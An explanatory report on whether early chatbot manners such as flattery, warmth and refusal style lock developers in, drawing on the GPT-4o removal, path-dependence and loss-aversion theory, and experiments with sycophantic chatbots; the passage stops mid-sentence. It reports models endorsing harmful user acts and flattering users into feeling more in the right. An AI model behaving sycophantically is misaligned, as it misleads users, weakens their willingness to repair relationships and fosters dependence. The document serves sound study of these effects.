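# How early chatbot behaviour shapes user expectations and limits later changes

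## The claim, its four links and the rival explanations

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers adjust or replace these models every few months, often under the same product name, so a regular user may find the same app chattier, blunter or more cautious than it was the week before. Many people hardly notice, but others care a great deal. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

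Episodes like that one suggest a more general claim. People get used to the way a chatbot refuses, flatters, comforts and obeys. If its developer later decides that some of this behaviour was a mistake, it is hard to remove because users complain in public and may switch to a competitor. Economists call this lock-in. A past choice persists because leaving it has become costly, even if another would now be better. If the claim is right, decisions that companies made quickly about products they barely understood could shape chatbots for years.

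### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

The developer first trains the model to continue text from books and the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model knowledge and fluency but no consistent manner. The resulting "base model" matches the tone of the text it continues, whether that is a rude forum thread or a sermon.

The training that follows the creation of the base model does most to set a chatbot's tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. The company first trains the base model on examples of good answers, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules and whether users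 like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Some signals draw on human ratings, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges that these ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A developer can also change a chatbot's manner without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list such a change on January 22, 2026, which made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Before releasing a new version widely, the company may run an A/B test, in which a small number of randomly chosen users get the new version and staff compare their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

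A new system prompt can alter a chatbot's tone within hours, so the difficulty of changing course can't be purely technical. If there is lock-in, much of it has to come from users and revenue. But users' opinions also shape the chatbot through ratings and A/B tests, long before anyone protests. A chatbot could stay flattering through one model after another because people keep giving flattery a thumbs-up, even if nobody has grown used to it.

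### Refusal style, sycophancy, warmth and compliance

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot to polish a glowing review of her own café and says she plans to post it under an invented customer's name.

Compliance means doing all or part of what the user asks. A compliant reply might be, "Here's a tighter version: 'Best flat white in town, and they remembered my name.'"

Refusal style is how a chatbot declines, for example flatly, with a reason, or with a safe partial answer. A chatbot asked to polish a fake customer review might say, "I won't polish this, because readers would take it for a real customer's opinion. I can draft a note asking your regulars for honest reviews." It could also say only "I can't help with that", which expresses the same decision in another style. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants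 help writing an explicit story. The approved reply declines, explains the policy and offers to help with plot and character. One of the rejected replies also declines, but it only apologises.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear through unwarranted agreement, validation or praise, such as "This is superb. You have a real gift, and posting it is a smart move." It can also be an omission. In another example in the Spec, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Both sample replies praise the poem, and OpenAI faults the one that never mentions the syllables.

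Warmth is a friendly, caring, personal manner, as in "Filling tables in a slow month is stressful, and it's plain how much you care about the place." A chatbot can say this without endorsing the fake review, and could follow it as easily with a refusal as with a rewrite.

People often confuse warmth with sycophancy, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. Amanda Askell, a lead author of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that saying something hard to hear, without harshness, is a way of showing care. Her employer, Anthropic, measures sycophancy with an automatic classifier. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, it checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. None of these criteria penalises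 kindness. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, so a single rate for a whole model can hide large differences between topics.

A chatbot can also be warm without relationship-seeking, which means behaving so as to build a personal bond. In the Spec's example of a user who mentions feeling lonely, the approved reply expresses sympathy and offers to talk. In the rejected reply, the chatbot says it wishes it could hold the user and calls the user special.

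### Predicting, feeling entitled, liking

"Expectation" is ambiguous here. A user may predict that a chatbot will behave in some way, feel entitled to that behaviour, or just like it.

People can form expectations of a product before they use it. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, gathered 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and compared the themes of discussion before and after major releases. The largest increase they found for any theme came with the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, when the share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points. Users asked why they couldn't yet have the real-time voice and camera features that OpenAI had just demonstrated on stage. They had never used those features, so their expectations came from the demonstration.

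Users express entitlement differently, as a claim to a right. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied posts on X that protested against GPT-4o's removal. One user wrote "I want to be able to pick who I talk to" and called this a basic right. Another complained that the older models had been "so much more creative than GPT-5". This complaint is about liking, or perhaps quality, and someone who had just tried both models for the first time could make it too.

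The three do not always go together. A long-time user may confidently predict flattery and be sick of it. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o much more flattering, many users said the excess made the model unusable, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). A newcomer may enjoy a warm reply on the first day without any prior view of what chatbots owe people. A subscriber may feel entitled to a model because they pay for it, whatever its manner.

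Only expectations that past behaviour has produced count towards the claim about lock-in. These can be hard to separate from liking, since tastes can also grow with use. The practical test is whether a person without the same history would share the preference.

### The four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. Early behaviour forms expectations. What a chatbot does in a person's first weeks or months of use sets what that person predicts and feels owed.
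2. Users react against departures from it, by complaining, campaigning or cancelling.
3. Developers respond to the reaction, by restoring the old behaviour, softening the change or putting it off.
4. What they keep is something they would otherwise have dropped.

"Early" means early in a user's own experience, so the behaviour need not date from the first chatbots. GPT-4o arrived a year and a half after ChatGPT, but it was the default model, the one users get without choosing, for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) gives this as the longest run of any model since the original. People who signed up during those fifteen months first knew ChatGPT as GPT-4o.

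A chain like this is weaker than it sounds because every link must hold. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. Some links are also harder to check than others. Protests and company reversals happen in public, but showing that early behaviour formed the expectation requires knowing what the same people would have wanted after a different start. Showing that a developer kept something against its own judgement requires knowing what it would have done if users had stayed quiet.

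GPT-4o's return illustrates the difficulty. It clearly shows that users can change a company's decision, but it is much less clear that it shows a company keeping a fault. The entry for GPT-5 in OpenAI's release notes presents the switch as a simplification, with one system choosing the right model automatically, and doesn't mention any defect in GPT-4o's manner. Bringing GPT-4o back therefore didn't necessarily mean giving up a correction.

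The chain can preserve good behaviour as well as bad. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT more flattering, users objected, and OpenAI withdrew it. If users objected because they were attached to the familiar chatbot, their attachment helped restore the better version.

### Three rival explanations

Users might have protested, and developers might have given way, for reasons that have little to do with what anyone was used to.

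The simplest rival explanation is that people like being flattered and comforted, and would like it from any chatbot at any time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides tentative evidence for this, as more companies seemed to be making their chatbots more flattering and comforting in the autumn of 2025, after the fight over GPT-4o. Lock-in explains why a company would keep a behaviour at its old level, but demand explains much better why a company would increase it.

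Alternatively, the old model may have been better at what people used it for. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. Even emotional complaints like these can be about quality, as when a writer's drafts have got worse, but commentators tended to treat them as grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) noted that no published study had yet measured whether the newer models had lost anything, and set out to measure it.

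Users may instead object to losing a choice. If so, a company could provoke a protest by withdrawing almost any option, including from people who seldom picked it.

These explanations make different predictions about new users, who never had the old version, and long-standing ones.

| Explanation | New users | Long-standing users |
|---|---|---|
| They are used to the old behaviour (the claim) | Feel no special pull towards it | Object to a change in either direction, and object less as they adjust |
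| They like the behaviour regardless | Prefer it at first sight, about as strongly as anyone | Prefer it too, and would welcome even more of it, up to a point |
| The old model did their tasks better | Get better results from it | Also get better results from it; complaints fade once the new model catches up |
| They object to losing a choice | Hardly react, having lost nothing | Object to the removal itself; calm returns with the menu, even if few people then pick the old model |

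A single user's complaint can fit more than one of these explanations. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes an English-speaking user who complained about performance, saying that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself, and about choice, wishing that the earlier model were still available as an option. A Japanese user quoted in the same paper described the old model as a friend of the heart, reported crying all morning, and also asked to be allowed to choose. Counting such comments can show which grievances people voice, but not which one would have been enough to set off the protest.

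There is also an intermediate case. Some of the users Lai studied had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its outputs. The old model was better for them, but only because of the time they had put in. A newcomer would not share their loss, which fits the claim that a user's history matters. But these users were tied to the model by their working routines, and they might have happily given up its compliments.

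Comparing new users with long-term ones also has a flaw. People who found GPT-4o cloying had good reason to stop using it, so those who remained after a year were disproportionately people who had liked it from the start. The two groups could therefore differ because of who stayed, even if no habit had formed.

Random assignment avoids this problem. A study could give newcomers either a warm or a cool version of the same model for several weeks, then switch half of each group to the other version. If habit drives the reaction, both switched groups should be unhappier than the people who weren't switched. If people just like warmth, those who moved from cool to warm should be pleased. Checking that both versions do tasks equally well would control for performance. Letting some of the switched users change back at will would show how much of the irritation came from having no choice. Several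 of these explanations could be true together, in which case the study should estimate how much each contributes.

### What "misaligned" means here

In AI research, a misaligned system is roughly one whose behaviour departs from what its makers or users intend. For this claim, it is more useful to call behaviour misaligned only if it goes against the developer's own stated standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The fourth link can then be checked without first settling what an ideal chatbot would be like. This definition also means that the four behaviours can't all be judged alike. The Spec rules out sycophancy but approves of warmth, so a developer that gives in to users has kept a misaligned behaviour if it restores unearned praise, but not if it restores a friendly tone.

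OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully match the Spec, partly because training lags behind new rules and partly because training can teach things nobody intended. So a fault may persist without any influence from users, because the developer tried to remove it and failed.

Users may also reject the developer's standard for what counts as better. The definition of lock-in refers to an alternative that "would now be preferable", and in this claim the preference is the developer's. Some of the people who fought for GPT-4o would say that OpenAI had been right the first time. One protester in Lai's collection wrote, "The Human-AI connection is not a bug." OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default could suit every preference.

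## Theories of why an early behaviour might stick

### The keyboard and the head start

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, who kept rearranging the keys of his machine because the typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Remington began producing the machine in 1873. QWERTY's early lead was small. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

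David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. A typewriter was useful only if typists knew its layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, buyers had more reason to choose QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more typists a reason to learn it. Retraining a typist was also expensive, while fitting a different keyboard to a new machine was cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

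*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how a small lead can grow through increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. If the first three all happen to prefer A, the fourth buyer, who prefers B, still takes A, because A is now worth 8 + 3 = 11 to them and B only 10 + 0 = 10. Every later buyer also takes A.

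Any lead of more than 2 has this effect. At a lead of exactly 2, a buyer who prefers the lagging technology is indifferent, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, assumes that such a buyer picks at random. Let p₁ and p₂ be the leader's chances of taking the whole market from a lead of 1 and a lead of 2. From a lead of 2, the next buyer has a three in four chance of extending the lead, so p₂ = 3/4 + p₁/4. From a lead of 1, the next buyer either ties the two technologies, which leaves even chances, or extends the lead to 2, so p₁ = 1/4 + p₂/2. Solving these equations gives p₁ = 5/7, so the first buyer's choice has a 71% chance of taking the whole market. On average, the outcome is settled after about six buyers.

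Neither technology is better overall in this example. Arthur also gave an example in which the wrong technology wins, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss at length in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with use and overtakes A once more than 30 people have adopted it. Each buyer sensibly picks A, so no one adopts B.

Economists disagree about how often this happens. David himself said his story was only an illustration. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence that QWERTY is inferior, and cite video recorders as a case where a head start mattered little. Sony's Betamax had been on sale for two years when RCA launched its VHS machines in the United States in 1977. VHS tapes ran longer, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. In laboratory market experiments described in Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the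 Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which buyers stayed with an inferior product.

### Whether chatbot manners have increasing returns

QWERTY spread because typists wanted the keyboard that other people's offices had. But a chatbot that opens every answer with a compliment is no more useful to you if your friend's does the same, and a company can offer a friendly version and a dry one side by side without compatibility problems. In terms of the example above, the bonus from each earlier adopter is close to zero, so people choose whichever version they like.

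Other possible explanations are weaker. Other people's prompts are worth copying only if your model reacts as theirs does, and firms that build on a model tune their software to its behaviour. A developer with more users collects more ratings, which help it refine its chatbot's existing manner. People may also come to regard one manner as the way chatbots talk, which gives rival companies a reason to copy it. But these benefits probably level off, since the hundred-millionth user adds very few new prompting tips. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, found that competing technologies can share a market indefinitely when returns level off.

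A person's own history with a chatbot is a more plausible source of increasing returns. With each month of use, they learn how to phrase requests and when to distrust the answers, so the chatbot becomes more useful to them than to a newcomer. This can't move a whole market to one standard, as happened with typing, but it can make millions of people individually reluctant to change.

Chatbots also differ from keyboards in having an owner. David emphasised that nobody had designed the system of typists, employers, schools and manufacturers, so nobody was in a position to redesign it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership often removes this problem. They recast Arthur's two technologies as two towns, each of which becomes more attractive to firms as more of them move in. A landowner in the town with the better long-run prospects can subsidise the first arrivals and recover the money in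 rent from later ones. They calculate that if 100 firms are expected, the owner of the better town could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements and the owner of the worse town up to 1,450, so the better town should win.

A chatbot developer is better placed than either landowner, because it can change the product for everyone at once. QWERTY could persist because thousands of people would have had to switch layouts together, but a chatbot's manner can't persist for that reason. If it sticks, either the company has decided that a change isn't worth making, or its training methods keep recreating the old behaviour.

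### Which kind of path dependence the claim needs

"Path dependence" is the general term for outcomes that depend on early events, and Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers use it for very different things. They separate three degrees:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life.
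- **Second degree:** the choice turns out worse than an alternative and is costly to reverse, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- **Third degree:** people know, or could have known, of a better option whose benefits exceed the cost of getting to it, and they still don't get it.

The claim about chatbots needs a stronger kind of path dependence than the hair-parting example, because the developer has to regret something. Second-degree path dependence is enough for all four links. Suppose a company discovers only after launch that its model flatters people too much, and that removing the flattery would lose the company more than the improvement is worth. This fits the definition of lock-in given at the start, though Liebowitz and Margolis would deny that it is inefficient, because the costs of changing course are as real as any others.

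Critics of the industry often make the stronger claim that a company keeps the flattery even though users and the public would be better off after the change, disruption included. This is third-degree path dependence, and it is harder to establish. It could arise if users would adjust within a month but the company could not tolerate a bad month. It could also arise because a company's losses differ from society's. When an annoyed subscriber moves to an equally good competitor, the company loses the whole subscription, but the only loss to society is the trouble of switching. A developer may therefore decline a change that would benefit society overall.

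### Losses against a reference point

Loss aversion could explain why users would mind a cooler chatbot. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, proposed that people compare each option with a reference level, and that a loss from that level affects their choices more than an equal gain. If so, someone used to a very warm chatbot will mind losing some warmth more than a newcomer would enjoy gaining the same amount.

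*Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment that isolates the effect. Some students were given a coffee mug and asked the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others, who had no mug, chose between receiving a mug and receiving money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but the typical owner wanted at least $7.12, while the typical chooser would take $3.12 instead of a mug. In a related study, students who had just received a pen were more than twice as likely as others to choose it over chocolate, although they rated it no more attractive. Similarly, users' strong complaints about losing a chatbot don't necessarily mean that they like it more than non-users would.

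The closest parallel to a chatbot update in that article is a survey of Californian electricity customers. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and both could choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with the reliable supply preferred what they had, as did 58% of the group with frequent power cuts. Only about 6% of the second group wanted the reliable service at a 30% higher price. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that the customers with poor service may have learned to live with it. That possibility is part of the claim about chatbots, since learned routines are one way a user's past could matter.

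In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh on average 1.955 times as much as equal gains. *Reference Dependence Loss Aversion and Brand Choice* reports significant loss aversion outside the laboratory too, in supermarket scanner data. The 607 estimates all date from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so applying the average to a chatbot's tone is an extrapolation.

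Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, argue that the reference point is what a person recently expected to get, rather than what they have now, as is usually assumed. Someone who earns $50,000 after expecting $60,000 feels a loss, even if they earned less the year before. In their model, total satisfaction is the ordinary value of what a person gets plus a term for gains and losses relative to those expectations. This fits the users Rahimzadeh and colleagues found at GPT-4o's launch, who were disappointed not to get voice features they had never had.

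The two answers have different implications for a developer. If users compare a change with the status quo, it hurts whenever it comes. If they compare it with what they expected, those who believe that models come and go every few months have less to lose, just as a shopkeeper doesn't feel a sale as a loss of stock. A long notice period should then make the change less painful. But a later paper, *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008), assumes that changes in beliefs about the future can themselves be painful, and that bad news hurts more than good news pleases. In that case, some of the distress comes earlier, on the day of the announcement.

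Marketing researchers use a related model. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) treated satisfaction as depending on what customers expected and on the gap between that and what they got, which he called disconfirmation. Satisfaction then affects whether they intend to buy again. He tested the model in a field study of people who did and did not get a flu inoculation. On this model, a cool reply that satisfies a newcomer will disappoint a long-standing user who is used to warmer ones.

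"Expected" here means predicted. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* points out that a customer who expects bad service and gets it has had the expectation confirmed but is hardly satisfied. Researchers have therefore tried other standards of comparison, including what customers desire and what they think is fair. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* reports a laboratory experiment in which perceived performance also affected satisfaction directly, apart from any comparison with expectations. So users could be as satisfied as before with a cooler model if it did its job noticeably better, but one that did its job worse would annoy even people who expected nothing.

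### How far a developer would go

A small invented example shows how loss aversion could stop a developer partway. Put warmth on a scale from 0 to 10. The developer has concluded that 4 is right, and its users are used to 8. Let w be the warmth it chooses next. Its payoff is

−(w − 4)² − 4 × max(0, 8 − w).

The squared term is the penalty for missing its own ideal, and this penalty grows quickly with distance. The other term is the penalty for upsetting users. It is 4 for every point that warmth falls below the 8 they are used to, and zero if warmth stays at 8 or rises.

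If the developer keeps warmth at 8, the total loss is 16, all from missing the ideal. Lowering warmth to 4 also gives a loss of 16, all from angry users. The best choice is in between. At warmth w, a small reduction lowers the first loss by 2(w − 4) per point and raises the second by 4 per point. These rates are equal at w = 6, so the developer moves only halfway, for a total loss of 12.

If half the users are new and have no reference point, only the other half feel a loss, so the 4 becomes 2 and the developer stops at 5. A fast-growing product should therefore be easier to correct than one whose users have all used it for years.

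| Assumption changed | Where the developer stops |
|---|---|
| None (everyone is used to 8, each lost point costs 4) | 6 |
| Half the users are new | 5 |
| Each lost point costs 8 | 8, no change at all |
| Users are used to 5 instead of 8 | 5, no change at all |
| Users adjust fully after one period, and the developer plans for four periods | 4.5 |

In the fourth row, a chatbot that is one point too warm stays as it is, while one that is four points too warm becomes two points less warm. Losses of this form shrink large faults but leave small ones unchanged, so a developer that tones down an obvious excess may still be locked into what remains.

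The last row depends on whether reference points adapt, which experiments that switch people to a cooler chatbot can test. If people get used to each new level, users feel the loss once, while the developer benefits from the better behaviour in every later period. Over T periods the best level is 4 + 2/T, which approaches the ideal as T grows. A developer that looks only one period ahead moves to 6. Once users have adjusted, they would lose 4 per point from the next step down and the developer would gain less than 4, so its impatience keeps it at 6 for good even though users adapt fully.

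A gradual change is no easier on users in this example, because each point lost hurts them by 4 however many steps the developer takes, and going slowly only delays the benefit. Kőszegi and Rabin's fuller account makes gradual change look even worse. They assume that people are most sensitive to changes close to their reference point, so four small losses, with time to adjust between them, hurt more than one loss of the same total size. Gradual change helps if users don't notice small steps, which is possible with something as hard to measure as tone.

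The example leaves out competitors, treats warmth as a single quantity, and relies on the developer knowing exactly how much it will lose for each point of warmth it removes. It also leaves out the possibility that users would enjoy more warmth than they are used to. Suppose the loss term is replaced with plain demand, so that every user, new or old, is worth 4 more to the developer for each extra point of warmth. The payoff becomes −(w − 4)² + 4w, and the best level is again 6. A developer that drops from 8 to 6 and stops there could therefore be responding to users' habits or simply to their liking for warmth. If the chatbot started at 4, the developer would leave it there if habit were the only force, but would raise it to 6 under plain demand.

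### Leaving, complaining and wanting it back

The 4 in that example stands for whatever unhappy users can do to a company. Economists who study switching costs look at how easily users can leave. In their survey of this work, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer (2007) describe customers who have invested in one supplier and would have to repeat the investment with another. A chatbot user may have months of saved conversations, carefully worded instructions and a sense of what the model gets wrong. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the general rule that people stay with an old technology unless the present value of the gain from a new one exceeds the cost of switching.

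High switching costs largely count against the claim that early behaviour limits later changes, because a company is less likely to lose customers by annoying them if they can't easily leave. Users who are tied to ChatGPT therefore give OpenAI more freedom to change it. The exception is a change that makes users' earlier effort worthless. If a new model makes a user's old prompts useless, that user has to relearn something whether they stay or go, and switching to a competitor takes no more effort than adapting to the update. So cancellations should be most common when a model is replaced, particularly among people with elaborate routines, and rarer when saved memories and instructions still work afterwards.

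Farrell and Klemperer also describe how firms in such markets offer bargains to attract new customers, then charge them more once they are tied in. A chatbot company competing for newcomers similarly has a reason to choose a tone that wins them over in the first ten minutes, even if its regular users would prefer plainer answers. This incentive could keep a chatbot flattering even if no one had grown used to flattery.

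Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, described two ways people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. People tend to complain less when leaving is easy, while loyalty discourages them from leaving and gives them a reason to speak up. When a company withdraws a particular model, users who leave can't get that model from a competitor. Protests should therefore be louder over the loss of a model that people regard as irreplaceable than over a fault they can avoid by switching to a rival product.

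Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality, and whose complaints would be most effective, are often the first to leave when they have an alternative. So a developer that judges user opinion by protests hears little from users who already left because of the flattery.

Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) argued that people who lose a freedom they believed they had are driven to restore it, and find the forbidden option more attractive than before. This would explain why users might protest at losing a choice they seldom made, and it implies that a model becomes more popular on the day its developer announces its removal. The theory also predicts that users will object more to the removal of a named model from a list, which takes away a choice, than to a quiet cooling of the model's tone under the same name, which does not obviously do so. Users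 who only miss the old warmth should object about equally to both.

### Ratings and text from earlier models

User ratings can preserve a behaviour without any protest, and they become less representative as dissatisfied users leave.

An early behaviour might stick because users who dislike it leave, and those who remain rate it more favourably. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users prefer flattering answers and 40 prefer plain ones. If the chatbot flatters and 20 of the 40 leave, support for flattery in the ratings rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. A developer that trains on those ratings will conclude that people want more flattery, and a more flattering version may drive away some of the remaining 20.

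An early behaviour can also persist through training text. People publish what chatbots write, and later models are trained on web text that includes it. Developers also train models on model-written answers, which can pass on an old model's habits of phrasing and praise directly. A developer could in principle interrupt this route by filtering its training text, and the route through ratings by collecting them from people outside its customer base.

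*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models such a loop mathematically. It uses "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays so, whereas elsewhere this report uses the term for a situation that is hard to leave. In the model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults an AI system, which forms its own estimate by combining everyone's opinions. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

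Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. If n × λ₁ × λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth, but if it is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 give a product of 1, and raising both to 0.11 gives 1.21, which is enough for lock-in. Much smaller weights would be enough with millions of users, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to place less trust in each opinion as a group grows.

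The model can also be applied to manners, though less rigorously. Suppose the unknown quantity is how much praise a decent piece of work deserves. Users of a chatbot that praises generously come to see this as normal and rate its answers by that standard. The developer then treats the ratings as independent evidence of what people want. Qiu and colleagues themselves criticise current training methods for treating human preferences as a source of truth that the AI model has not influenced. A written standard such as OpenAI's Model Spec could weaken this loop, because it gives the developer a target that doesn't move with the ratings.

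Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on a contested topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics tested, the group's opinions clustered near one extreme. Because these were language models told to trust an authority, the result shows that the mechanism can work but provides little evidence of how people would behave.

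Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models, held through a third-party website. They measured how varied the ideas in users' own messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend changed direction when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. Over the long run, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

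Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of those differences could change what people type. The evidence supports the claim about chatbot manners even less directly, because it concerns a narrowing of users' ideas about politics rather than a growing taste for praise. Qiu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen people. The same tool could remove the compliments from one group's replies for a few months and leave another group's unchanged. If the loop is real, the two groups should come to disagree about how much praise a good answer contains.

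## Experiments on flattery and agreement

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that differ in how much they agree with users, usually for a few minutes and in one case for three weeks. These experiments can test whether people like sycophancy when they encounter it in a new chatbot, as the simplest alternative to the lock-in claim predicts.

### Agreement in personal conflicts

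In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 messages about things people had done or were thinking of doing. On average the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. Some of the messages were ordinary requests for advice, where human advisers affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. Another 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the poster had lost the vote, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The remaining messages described harmful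 acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect the people who get them. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans in advance. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a single reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

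After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a drop of 10%. Their trust in the chatbot's competence and in its integrity was about 0.4 points higher, and they were 0.6 points more inclined to return to it with similar questions, a rise of 13%. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined quarrels. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% in one and 28% in the other, and the intention to return rose by 0.8 and 1.0 points.

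One of the experiments with imagined quarrels also varied the tone, making half the replies warm and informal and half neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or whether they would come back. At least in a single written reply, people responded to the agreement rather than the friendliness.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison model in these experiments as one told to criticise the user politely. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and note that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, the "sycophantic" model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The experiment therefore compared a typical chatbot with an unusually critical one, and people may have been less willing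 to return to the critical one partly because they disliked being criticised.

If people liked agreement because chatbots had accustomed them to it, regular users of AI should have shown a stronger preference for it. Cheng and colleagues checked many personal traits, including how much participants used AI, and none significantly changed the effect of sycophancy on trust or the intention to return. This fits the explanation that people like agreement regardless of their past experience with chatbots. The evidence is weak, though, because someone can use a chatbot every day for tasks like fixing spreadsheets and rarely encounter flattery.

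### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added the missing neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Their five preregistered studies involved 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. For the neutral version, a second step removed validating language from the replies, because GPT-4o tends to validate people even when it isn't told to. Two of the studies also used a challenging version, which questioned the user's reasoning.

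The first three studies were short. In the first, 228 people said what help they would want with a personal problem. They valued care and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second, another 391 people discussed such a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel valued (d = 0.73), but no better for information. The value d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In the third, 592 people had a similar conversation and then predicted how a talk with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d =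 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26).

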